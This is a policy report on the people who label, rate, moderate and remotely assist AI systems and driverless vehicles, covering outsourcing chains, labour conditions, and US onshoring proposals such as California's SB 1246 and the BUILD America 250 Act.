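# Where the Humans Who Oversee AI Work, and Why It Matters

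## The people who oversee AI systems and how their work is organised

AI systems depend on people at nearly every stage of development and use. People label the images used to train a car's software to recognise pedestrians. They compare a chatbot's answers, remove posts that break a platform's rules, and help driverless cars when the software cannot determine what to do next. In this report, an *overseer* is anyone whose judgement helps to train, check, correct or stop an AI system. Many overseers live far from the public that the systems serve. They often work under another country's law for an *outsourcing firm*, a company that employs or contracts overseers on behalf of an AI developer or platform. Some legislators want part of this work done in their own country, and in 2026 California adopted such a rule for people who drive vehicles by remote control.

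Estimates of the number of overseers vary widely. AFP (2025) wrote of millions of people who feed data into AI models. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, put the number who train the large general-purpose models at "likely tens of thousands" and found too little public data for an exact count.

### Where a person's judgement enters the system

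A *labeller* marks up the images, text or video from which a model learns. During training, the model predicts a label, and the training procedure measures the gap between the prediction and the labeller's label, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink it. The procedure treats the labeller's label as correct. If a tired labeller tags a cyclist as a pedestrian, training pushes the model towards "pedestrian", and only a second check will catch the mistake.

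A *rater* scores or compares a model's outputs. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many such picks train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which output people prefer. It gives each answer a number r, and the standard formula turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

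P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the raters' actual choices as well as it can. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. A rater's pick therefore shapes replies to prompts that no person ever rated, and so does a rater's consistent mistake. (Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the comparisons directly.)

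Ratings also help test algorithms. Kirn Gill II, a rater at the outsourcing firm Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about comparing search results from two versions of Google's algorithm side by side.

A *moderator* decides whether content breaks a platform's rules and should come down. The decision takes effect at once, and it can also become a labelled example for a classifier, the program that sorts new posts into permitted and forbidden. Moderators' decisions also affect language models because, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, moderators have already reviewed much of the social media text that developers collect for them. Moderators may have to work very quickly. One former moderator, whose account appears in Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, read up to 700 violent or sexually explicit texts a day, which leaves about 41 seconds for each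 over an eight-hour shift without a break.

### Advice, driving and monitoring

The fourth role is the remote operator, who helps a machine that is already moving or stuck in traffic. Most remote operators give *remote assistance*, which means they advise a vehicle or robot that stays in control of its own movement. According to AVSC (2023), an industry body that writes best practices for automated vehicles, a vehicle that meets a situation beyond its design can request help from a person, who sends back guidance without directly controlling it. The guidance is one more input to the driving software, which at the robotaxi company Waymo can use or reject it.

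*Remote driving* means that a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) used a passing manoeuvre to distinguish this from *remote assistance*, in which the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre on its own. *Latency* is the time a signal takes to travel between machine and operator, not counting the operator's thinking time. It matters more for remote driving because the driver needs an up-to-date picture at every instant, while an assistant only has to answer a question.

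California's April 2026 rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants in law. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a remote driver to have a state permit, a licence held for three years and a nearly clean record, with no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs a valid driver's licence, plus training and certification for each type of request.

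The standards body BSI (2023) lists monitoring, assistance and driving as distinct parts of remote operation. The Californian rules require the manufacturer to have a system that constantly tracks the vehicle's status and communication link, but this duty does not require an assistant to watch the road. An assistant who sees a car only when it requests help cannot catch an error that the car has not detected.

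The line between advising and driving is less clear than the definitions suggest. California requires every remote assistant to be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop. BSI excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance, so an assistant who halts a car to prevent a crash may count as an adviser in California but as more than an adviser under BSI's definition. Companies also differ. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), which drew on answers from seven vehicle companies, reports that Tesla's remote staff can take control and drive at up to 10 miles per hour.

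### How much of the judging AI now does

AI does part of this work. A developer can give a model a written list of principles, have it pick the better of two answers, and use those choices to train a reward model, as it would a person's. Platforms run classifiers over posts and send doubtful ones to moderators. People write the principles, check samples of the AI's decisions and decide the uncertain cases.

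It is much harder to determine how much of the work machines do, because companies don't disclose the figures. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's 2026 study for the Dutch research group SOMO, reports that in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused even to disclose which human annotation services they used. All seven vehicle companies likewise declined to tell Senator Markey's office how often their remote staff step in. Staffing gives a rough idea for one of them, Waymo, which in February 2026 had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

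The evidence on labelling and rating is indirect, but it suggests that the work is going to different people more than it is ending. The newsletter AI for Social Impact describes US intermediaries that recruit doctors, lawyers and scientists on gig contracts to score outputs, stress-test a model's reasoning and label "tricky edge cases". Silva finds that data workers increasingly test chatbots after release for accuracy and harmful content. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also list tasks whose goals are hard to specify, such as spotting emotion or bias in a text. Of the US workers they surveyed, 36% believed that they were training AI to replace their own jobs. This figure doesn't measure actual job losses, though these workers do see which tasks stop coming in.

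If people keep mainly the hard cases, they can make a smaller share of the judgements without losing influence. Each judgement they still make may settle something that the machine could not, so the overseer's expertise and time matter more.

### From developer to worker

The companies that build AI systems rarely employ the people who do their labelling and rating. Silva searched public sources and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Amazon appeared to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but that is weak evidence of where their workers are.

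Some intermediaries are ordinary outsourcing firms, with staff and often offices. Others are crowdwork platforms, where people sign up as independent contractors and earn money for each completed task that the client approves. There can be several companies between the client and the worker. Google, for example, hires GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that GlobalLogic employs some workers directly and takes others from at least seven staffing firms, which often give them no paid holidays. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes contracts that run through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens.

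Instructions and time limits pass down this chain with little change. Workers receive the developer's guidelines and often use its software, as Sama's staff in Nairobi did when they worked in Meta's own tools. More than half of the surveyed US workers who had an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

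Data pass down to workers too, and their judgements come back up. Access to the data creates *insider risk*, the chance that someone with authorised access deliberately or carelessly leaks, sells, sabotages or misuses it. Buyers take an interest in this risk. Amazon's cloud business, for example, screens the labelling vendors it recommends for cybersecurity and for whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no indication that it screens them for labour conditions. Secrecy also keeps information from workers. Dias (2026), in *Data Work is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, notes that workers who sell selfies or footage of their homes as training data often have no idea who buys them.

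Raters' pay depends on the firm at the top of the contracting chain. Google supplied about 30% of the revenue of Appen, an outsourcing firm whose US raters had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. In 2024, a year after that rise, Google announced that it would end the contract, citing efficiency, and moved the work to new suppliers. Appen cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 employees, and Silva could not establish how many contractors lost work. Other vendors almost certainly noticed the timing, though it does not prove that the rise led Google to end the contract.

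When workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have argued that the intermediary is the employer. A developer can therefore set the task, the tool and the deadline while another company has the legal duties towards the worker.

### Location, employment terms and jurisdiction

Location, employment terms and jurisdiction are separate variables, though public debate tends to treat "overseas", "badly paid" and "beyond the law" as one condition. *Location* is where the overseer physically works. *Employment terms* cover pay, security, hours, training, time per task, confidentiality duties and the right to complain or organise. *Jurisdiction* is the legal system whose courts, regulators and police can reach a person, firm or record. Four typical workers show how the three can vary independently. The US pay figures are medians from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey.

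| Worker | Location | Employment terms | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee at a US site | United States | Minimum wage, overtime and discrimination law apply; $21 an hour full-time | US authorities can reach worker and employer |
| US gig contractor | United States, usually at home | No right to a minimum wage, overtime or workers' compensation; $20.50 an hour | US authorities can reach worker and, as a rule, platform |
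| Outsourcing firm's employee in Manila | Philippines | A contract under Philippine employment law | Philippine authorities can reach worker and office; US authorities can reach the US client |
| Informally hired worker in Nairobi | Kenya | No written contract, no security | Kenyan authorities in principle, with few records to go on |

The two Americans work under the same legal system and earn almost the same hourly rate, but the contractor has fewer rights and is often not paid for time spent waiting. Only 30% of all the surveyed workers said they earned anything while no tasks were available. The contractor can still seek redress under US law. Scale AI, one of the largest data-labelling companies, has settled lawsuits that accused it of underpaying and misclassifying contractors in breach of Californian law, according to The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators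 are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025).

Terms vary just as much within a poorer country. The employee in Manila has a contract to enforce, but Philippine workers who labelled data for Google's self-driving division through Scale AI reported pay below the legal minimum and no health insurance or paid leave. In Nairobi, AFP found no law specific to data annotation. Kenya's general Employment Act covers formally employed labellers but is of little practical help to informal ones. Some foreign workers live in rich countries. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* opens with a prospective doctoral student in Brighton, England, who answered an advertisement to train language models for a US company.

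People conflate location with working conditions because the two do correlate. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, surveyed crowdworkers around the world and found substantially worse conditions in the Global South, even for the same tasks and the same client. AWU-CWA and TechEquity reply that the poor conditions familiar from the South are also widespread in the United States. Their evidence doesn't fully support that claim, because they surveyed only 160 people and found them through social media and worker networks, which probably attracts dissatisfied workers. The survey does show that being in the United States doesn't guarantee decent terms.

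### What an onshoring requirement can demand

An *onshoring requirement* is a rule that certain work must be done in the country whose public it affects. It can take several forms, with different effects.

The simplest location requirement is physical presence in the country. California's SB 1246 requires remote drivers to work from the United States, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the remote-driver provisions take effect in 2028. An earlier draft also covered remote assistants and the technicians who attend incidents on the street, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected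 that it imposed the same duties on two very different jobs. Companies can also make this commitment voluntarily, as the trucking firm Bot Auto did for its remote assistants, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*.

A rule can instead require citizenship or security clearance, as is common in defence work. This kind of rule restricts who does the work but not where they do it, so it could allow a citizen living abroad and exclude a foreigner working nearby.

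A local licence is meant to test competence, but requiring one may not be enough to keep remote work in the country. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out that the state's April 2026 rules allow this work to be done abroad, because California's vehicle regulator confirmed that it accepts a foreign driver's licence for it. SB 1246 requires a licence valid for operation in California, but the presence clause determines where the work is done.

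The last form requires a local legal entity, meaning a company that can be fined, sued or shut down through domestic courts, wherever its staff work. The Law Commission's *Remote driving*, its 2023 advice to the British government, comes close to this by proposing to license the companies that deploy remote drivers. The Commission did not think licensing was enough, so it also wanted a ban on remote driving from abroad until international agreements make enforcement possible.

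None of these forms of onshoring requirement covers employment terms, which need separate rules. Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* that a bill before the council of Washington, DC, in November 2026 would let a city department limit remote operators' hours and set how many vehicles each may handle. Without such rules, a US citizen with a Californian licence who labels images at home for a US company, paid by the task, would satisfy all of the onshoring requirements and still have no right to the minimum wage.

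## The case for requiring overseers to work in the country they serve

American supporters of onshoring have focused on one group of overseers, the people who assist driverless vehicles. Some cite safety and others cite jobs. The hardest argument to answer is about the reach of domestic law, because it holds even if a worker abroad does the job equally well.

### Senator Markey's investigation

The safety argument comes mainly from Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026, he sent 14 questions to seven companies that run driverless vehicles. The next day, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, he questioned Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who revealed that some of the company's remote assistants work overseas. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Markey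 that all of Aurora's assistants work in Texas and Pennsylvania, and five other companies also reported US staff only in their written replies.

| Company | Where assistants for US vehicles work | Can staff move a vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No |
| Nuro | United States | No |
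| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities | US staff only, at 2 mph, to get a stopped car off a fast road; unused outside training as of February 2026 |
| Zoox | United States | No |

Markey (2026) explained his reasoning most fully in his letter to Waymo, beginning with distance. A signal is more likely to arrive late or drop out over a longer connection, and an assistant who sees an outdated image of the road may give advice that no longer fits. Waymo replied that the route through the network matters far more than the distance, although its own figures show a longer delay from abroad.

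Markey also treats a driving licence as proof of a minimum standard of competence. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine licences, which he argues are no substitute for American ones because the rules of the road differ. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and recertifies all its assistants every six months. But traffic rules also vary between US states, and Waymo's American assistants are based in Arizona and Michigan while its cars run in six cities, so their licences don't prove that they know California's rules either. A strict licence rule would also exclude a few Motional assistants who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability.

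Markey also warns that staff abroad may be subject to foreign rules instead of US requirements on cybersecurity and data protection, and that they may receive video and audio of passengers and passers-by. Hostile actors, he adds, could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles, though he cites no case of this in the letter. Waymo says that its assistants never drive and that the car can refuse unsafe advice. Markey doubts the second claim because a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on an assistant's wrong information.

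Finally, he objects to the companies' refusal to disclose how often people intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't judge how much an assistant's location matters. If cars rarely need help, moving the assistants' jobs to the US would improve safety little. But the six companies with only US staff also refused to disclose the number, so moving the jobs would not bring it to light. Requiring companies to report it could, wherever their staff work.

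### Jobs

Unions were prominent backers of SB 1246, California's law on remote drivers. SEIU California, the state arm of a large service workers' union, sponsored the bill. The state's labour federation and a transit workers' union supported it, as did police chiefs and firefighters. Union leaders mostly argued for it on safety grounds. David Green, president of the local union SEIU 721, said in the announcement from Senator Dave Cortese's office that no company should use public streets "without clear accountability to the communities they serve". According to SEIU 1021's *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer*, members of the California Gig Workers Union rallied for the same cause in March 2026. Tesla spoke more directly about employment, telling Markey that its remote roles create "high-quality American jobs".

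The jobs argument is stronger than that slogan suggests. Driverless vehicles threaten driving jobs, and remote assistance is one of the few new jobs for which former drivers already have relevant skills. Aurora has retrained some of its vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences, as remote assistants. Interiano says assistants qualify for bonuses, shares and benefits. A truck driver in Texas can take such a job only if the company keeps it in the United States.

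The requirement would create few jobs, though. If Waymo brought home the Philippine half of its roughly 70 on-duty assistant posts, it would need roughly 150 people on 40-hour weeks to fill those 35 or so posts around the clock. A staffing ratio would require far more workers. The California Senate Committee on Transportation (2026) analysed an early draft of SB 1246 that would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis. For Waymo's 3,000 cars, that would mean 1,000 people on duty and a workforce of more than 4,000. The summary of the final bill from Cortese's office lists no such ratio.

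### What authorities can reach at home

The legal argument concerns what happens after an accident, so it applies even if an assistant in Manila is as careful and well trained as one in Michigan. Suppose a car follows an assistant's advice and injures a pedestrian. If the assistant works in Michigan, inspectors can visit the centre, a court can issue a subpoena (an order to testify or hand over documents), and a prosecutor can bring charges. If the assistant works in Manila, American authorities generally need help from Philippine authorities, which may come slowly or not at all.

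Licensing gives a regulator similar power over individuals, because it can stop the people it licenses from working. Markey compares remote assistants to airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground and are federally regulated. Waymo rejects the comparison because dispatchers follow a flight throughout, while its assistants answer single requests that usually take seconds, but a licensing regulator would have this power either way. Some of this already happens on a small scale. Nuro told Markey that California's vehicle regulator reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the necessary permits. Aurora requires a US licence partly so that it can check an applicant's official driving record.

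How much this adds depends on whom the authorities need to reach. Waymo is an American company that logs every exchange between an assistant and a car, and a US court can order it to produce those logs wherever the assistant sits. The assistant's location matters more when authorities need the assistant's own testimony or records that only an outsourcing firm holds. Waymo said in its reply that it supervises its overseas staff through "vendor partners", so it does use such firms.

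Jurisdiction is also useful only if there is a law to enforce. Markey's letter says that no federal or state law explicitly required remote operators to be sober on duty. Waymo tests 45% of its remote assistants at random every three months, but a company can only discipline or dismiss those who fail. If the job moved to the United States, American police could reach a drunk assistant but might have no offence to charge them with.

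The incidents behind SB 1246 are weaker support for a location rule. Cortese's office cites a car stranded near a grass fire in August 2025, which took a highway patrol officer about 30 minutes to reach and move. It also cites a San Francisco power cut that December, when about 1,500 Waymo cars reportedly stalled and emergency crews waited up to 53 minutes for help from vehicle companies. These failures were serious, but the office doesn't blame staff abroad for them in its account. The law's main remedies are local technicians, remote shutdown and fines, and the fines apply to a company wherever its assistants work. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a company can owe up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician.

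### The location clause in the federal truck bill

The most developed federal proposal is one clause in the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), which Sam Graves, a Republican, and Rick Larsen, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in May 2026. The National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026) describes the bill as a five-year, $580 billion programme for roads, bridges, public transport and railways. The bill also contains the first federal framework for driverless commercial vehicles. According to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*, the Transportation Department would have two years to complete national performance standards, which would replace varying state rules.

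Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes the location clause, which would require remote assistants, remote drivers and "driverless operations dispatchers" to be "physically located within the United States" or one of its territories. The clause would not require them to be U.S. citizens.

The mention of territories shows that the clause fits the argument about legal jurisdiction best. Guam is a US territory about 1,600 miles from Manila and nearly 6,000 miles from California. A company could comply by moving its assistants from Manila to Guam, but most of the distance to the vehicles would remain. The move would bring the assistants under US jurisdiction, since US courts and police operate in Guam.

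Other provisions deal with competence and fatigue. According to the law firm Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026), remote drivers, remote assistants and the safety drivers who ride along would all need a licence to operate a commercial vehicle. Federal hours-of-service rules, which limit how long truckers can work before they rest, would also cover safety drivers and some of the remote staff. These provisions could require more changes from Aurora than the location clause would, because its assistants already work in the United States but need only an ordinary licence and work 12-hour shifts.

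Sidley thinks the location clause is probably a response to the Senate hearing about staff abroad. The clause met little resistance in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, which approved the whole bill 62 to 2 in May, according to Particle.news' *House Committee Approves Federal Framework for Autonomous Trucks*. The full House had not yet passed the bill, although a law firm's alert by Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) is titled *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*.

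The bill was still not law in November 2026, and the advocacy group Transportation for America wanted Congress to start over. *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) made the case after the midterm elections, arguing that the committee would have many new members in January and should not begin from the work of those who were leaving. The committee's likely Democratic leader preferred to build on the existing text. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported that House Democrats' incoming transport leader had responded coolly to calls for a better bill. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it. The location clause therefore depends on a much larger fight over transport spending, though its sponsors could easily copy it into a new bill.

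### Why the rules miss Waymo's staff in the Philippines

The federal framework covers commercial motor vehicles. In federal safety law that term usually means a vehicle in interstate commerce that weighs more than 10,000 pounds, carries more than eight people for pay, or transports hazardous goods that require warning signs. A five-seat robotaxi meets none of these tests, although a large driverless shuttle might. If the bill follows the usual definition, its location clause won't apply to Waymo's cars. Waymo was the only one of Markey's seven companies with staff abroad, so the clause would mainly stop truck companies from doing the same.

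California's law has a similar gap. According to the Senate committee's April analysis, SB 1246 was partly a response to concern about Waymo's staff in the Philippines. Legislators then dropped the location rule for remote assistants, and the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 applies it only to remote drivers. Waymo says it has no remote drivers. Tesla's staff can drive remotely, but they already work in Texas and California.

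The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote drivers "in a very real sense", even if they are not steering the car from moment to moment. Markey likewise says that it can be hard to tell a specific directive from direct operation. If a regulator or court accepted this view, California's rule could apply to the Philippine centres. That seems unlikely while the state's own regulations define drivers and assistants separately, and legislators who wanted to cover assistants could have kept them in the bill.

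Proposals for passenger vehicles are less developed on this point. *Latta Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Autonomous Vehicles* (Office of Congressman Bob Latta, 2026) presents the SELF DRIVE Act as a way to strengthen safety requirements, clarify the powers of the federal road safety agency and improve crash data. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March that he would soon introduce a bill that would go further, setting reporting duties and standards for remote assistants' location, latency and qualifications. He does not appear to have introduced it by early December 2026. His February letter named only one state, Florida, as requiring remote operators to be in the country.

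### Companies that accept the idea

Much of the industry supports the federal truck bill. In a letter, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association called itself "particularly supportive" of the trucking provisions and linked them to competition with China. The Consumer Technology Association also backed the framework. Kodiak AI, a driverless truck company, thanked Representative Vince Fong for getting autonomous trucking into the bill, according to his office's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*.

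These endorsements are weak evidence that companies want a location rule. The groups were praising a package that offers truck developers a single national standard, which is very valuable to a business whose vehicles cross state lines. A company whose assistants already work in the United States also gives up little by accepting the clause, and it may gain if a rival can no longer use cheaper labour. Still, these groups evidently did not object to the clause strongly enough to withhold their support.

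Bot Auto has gone further than endorsing a bill by pledging to keep its assistants in the United States. FreightWaves reports that the assistants talk to police and other first responders and can take limited vehicle actions during an incident, but do none of the driving. The company says it made the pledge because an American supply chain must be "extremely resilient". Waymo also cites resilience, but in support of having centres in two countries. It says this makes its service harder to disrupt because another centre can take over when one fails.

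The six companies with only US staff have mostly described their current arrangements without promising to keep them. Motional wrote that its assistants were all in Las Vegas "at this time". Nuro's statement covered only people who supervise vehicles in the United States, which would leave it free to staff a foreign service from abroad, consistent with the onshoring principle.

Waymo's Event Response Team, which handles collisions, deals with the police and gathers data for regulators, is entirely in the United States. Supporters of onshoring can fairly point out that the company with the most to lose from a location rule already follows such a rule for its most serious incidents. Waymo attributes this to the team's seniority and specialist training, and says that its staff abroad do simpler tasks.

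### Labellers, raters and moderators

None of these bills, laws or pledges covers labellers, raters or moderators, because they define the jobs by a person's connection to a vehicle on the road. The citizenship and clearance rules common in defence work can cover people who label military data, but those rules exist to protect secrets and don't apply to the people who rate a public chatbot's answers.

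Much of Markey's argument would not apply to such work anyway. A label that reaches the developer a day late is still correct, and comparing two answers doesn't require a driving licence. The legal argument applies much better. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, an investigator might want to know what instructions its raters received and whether they had time to follow them. The developer could supply the written guidelines, but only the raters could say how they did the work, and a US court can compel a rater in Ohio to testify far more easily than one in Nairobi.

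## Two cases against a location rule

Opponents of location rules make two arguments that partly conflict. Waymo and the outsourcing industry make the *controls argument* that competent staff and strict safeguards keep people safe, and that a company can have both in either the Philippines or Michigan. Labour researchers and workers' organisations make the *labour argument* that the main problem with how companies organise oversight is bad employment terms, so a rule that moves the jobs doesn't fix them and punishes the workers who already suffer from them.

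### How Waymo controls its assistants

Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, set out the controls argument in detail in the company's 17 February 2026 letter to Senator Markey. About half of the roughly 70 assistants then on duty were in the Philippines, where Waymo works through vendors.

Waymo divides the work by difficulty. For the simplest requests, an assistant checks whether a car is empty or clean, and for harder ones, the assistant suggests a path around an obstacle. Assistants must pass a test for each type of request, and the software sends a request only to someone who has passed. They can open only the tools they have qualified to use, and they cannot access the system that enforces this. Collisions and other emergencies go to the US-based Event Response Team. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, for example, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, phoned 911 and later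 directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Some of Waymo's Philippine staff may well suggest paths, which can change where a car goes, since Waymo does not claim that they handle only trivial checks.

Applicants need a clean driving record for at least five years. They must also pass criminal background checks, a drug test, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Staff in the Philippines need English at level B2, the fourth of six levels on the European scale. Training combines lectures, shadowing, simulations that replay recorded events, and supervised work with the live tools. An assistant who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must retrain before taking live requests again. Random drug and alcohol tests take place every quarter. If each quarter's draw is independent of the others, about 91%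 of assistants are tested at least once a year.

For security, Waymo's assistants use only company devices with a hardware-backed login, may not bring personal devices onto the operations floor, and need a badge to enter.

Some of these controls compare well with those of companies that employ only US staff. The Waymo shifts that McNamara lists last nine hours, compared with 12 at Aurora, so we can infer little about how tired an assistant is from the country they work in.

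The best evidence for the controls argument comes from the school-bus incident that Senator Edward J. Markey holds against Waymo. On 12 January 2026, the car stopped for the bus in Austin and asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. His office used the case to ask whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The NTSB found that the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so a location rule would not have prevented the error. But the case also counts against Waymo, because an assistant who had been through its training and certification got a yes-or-no question wrong and the car acted on the answer.

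### What the audit tested

Most of this account comes from Waymo itself. The main outside check is a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Waymo (2025) reported that the auditors reviewed training and daily practice, spent several days at a site, and found that the programme followed AVSC's best practice for remote assistance. McNamara told Markey that the audit also covered cybersecurity and whether the staff were assisting the cars or driving them. The difference between assisting and driving matters legally because California's location rule applies only to remote drivers.

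As Waymo describes it, the audit tested procedures more than results. Waymo reports no error rate and no comparison of Philippine and American staff. Waymo also doesn't name the audited site, which may not have been one of the Philippine centres. The standard came from the industry, and Interiano says Aurora led AVSC's effort to define remote assistance. The assistant in Novi gave the wrong answer about two months after Waymo announced that it had passed the audit.

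Waymo could settle much of the dispute by publishing error rates for each centre, since it already measures assistants on correctness and handling time. But it declined to give Markey its incident logs, operating manuals or staffing ratios, which it considers confidential business information.

### The outsourcing industry and Philippine officials

Philippine officials and trade groups have mostly been responding to a different American proposal. The US Federal Communications Commission's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026) would limit companies' use of foreign call centres and raise standards at those that remain. The Philippine arguments would apply to remote assistants too, but few of them refer to vehicles.

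Barro (2026), in *BPO sector fights back against proposed US call center restrictions*, reports objections from three business groups, including IBPAP, the trade association for Philippine outsourcing firms. They argued that, without "a demonstrated causal link" between foreign centres and harm to consumers, a location rule would burden good providers and miss bad conduct elsewhere. They want regulators to measure results such as complaint resolution, fraud prevention and cybersecurity, wherever the work happens.

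The school-bus case supports the arguments against a location rule, since such a rule would have missed it. The demand for proof of a causal link is harder to accept for driverless vehicles, because the companies hold the data that could prove or disprove the link and refuse to release it.

India's outsourcing association, NASSCOM, has a more specific proposal. According to The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026), it wants a registry of trusted foreign providers, so that regulators would judge a company by its conduct. The Philippine government is more interested in an exemption. BusinessWorld's *House resolution seeks US talks to discuss call center reshoring* (2025) reports that Vincent Franco Frasco, a congressman from Cebu, filed a resolution calling for talks to obtain one. By June 2026, the Philippine House had adopted a resolution urging talks, and the ambassador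 in Washington was working with legislators and industry to seek exemptions. An exemption would protect Philippine jobs, but it would still be a rule about place, because it would cover even a careless centre in Cebu and exclude a careful one in Nairobi.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026) defends Waymo's choice in particular, relying on unnamed sources in the country. They cite the Philippine Data Privacy Act of 2012, independent cable connections to two sites on different islands, and staff with experience in mapping and vehicle tracking. CleanTechnica gives these more weight than low wages, which is hard to believe entirely. Barro cites estimates from the job site Indeed that put average annual pay for call-centre staff at $5,115 in the Philippines and $66,809 in the United States. These aren't the wages of Waymo's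 assistants, but a thirteenfold difference would be a strong incentive for almost any company.

Waymo also told Carscoops that it needs some staff outside the United States because it is expanding to cities such as London and Tokyo. This explains why Waymo employs people abroad, but not why they advise cars in Phoenix.

### Why supporters of onshoring don't trust the controls

Members of both parties have criticised Waymo's foreign centres. Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department to investigate the centres, citing road safety, "situational awareness" and national security. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the department said it would respond to him.

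The best reply to the controls argument is that many of the controls are voluntary. California requires training and certification for remote assistants, but a company could drop its random drug tests or its ban on personal devices without breaking any rule that Waymo cites. Someone has to check that the controls still work, and American inspectors can do that far more easily in Novi than in the Philippines.

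Waymo could partly address this by giving US regulators access to the Philippine centres as a condition of its permits. Regulators would then depend on a contract and continued cooperation, whereas in the US they could use a warrant. This matters less the more they trust the company, but Waymo's refusal to release its incident logs gives them little reason to trust it.

### Fairwork's standards and Sama's score

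The labour argument begins with the overseer's contract. Fairwork (2025) has turned this argument into a scoring system for outsourcing firms, with five principles worth two points each. A firm must earn the first point for a principle before it can earn the second. The researchers study documents, question managers and interview workers in confidence, and outside reviewers then score the evidence independently. A missing point means that Fairwork did not find enough evidence to award it, but does not prove that the firm broke the standard.

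Fairwork has evaluated Sama, a labelling company with centres in Kenya and Uganda, twice.

| Principle | Requirement for the first point | Requirement for the second point | Sama, 2023 | Sama, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair pay | Local minimum wage | Local living wage | 2 | 1 |
| Fair conditions | Safe working conditions | Paid leave and a safety net | 2 | 1 |
| Fair contracts | Decent contracts | Secure employment | 1 | 1 |
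| Fair management | Fair treatment | Clear systems for data, explanations and appeals | 0 | 0 |
| Fair representation | Freedom of association and a voice for workers | Democratic governance | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5 | 3 |

The fall from five to three doesn't mean conditions got worse. In 2023, Fairwork at first found no grounds for any points, then awarded five after Sama made or promised 24 changes. In 2025, it could not confirm seven of those changes, and it no longer gave points for promises that had not led to concrete improvements. It did find some progress. For instance, contracts lasted as long as the projects they covered, and Sama had stopped using invasive software to monitor workers' screens.

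During the second evaluation, Sama made or promised another 22 changes. One was to pay workers for compulsory meetings and for correcting rejected tasks, after workers had reported that both were unpaid. Fairwork accepted the new policy as sufficient evidence for the minimum-wage point, which was generous, since a written policy had not guaranteed results in 2023.

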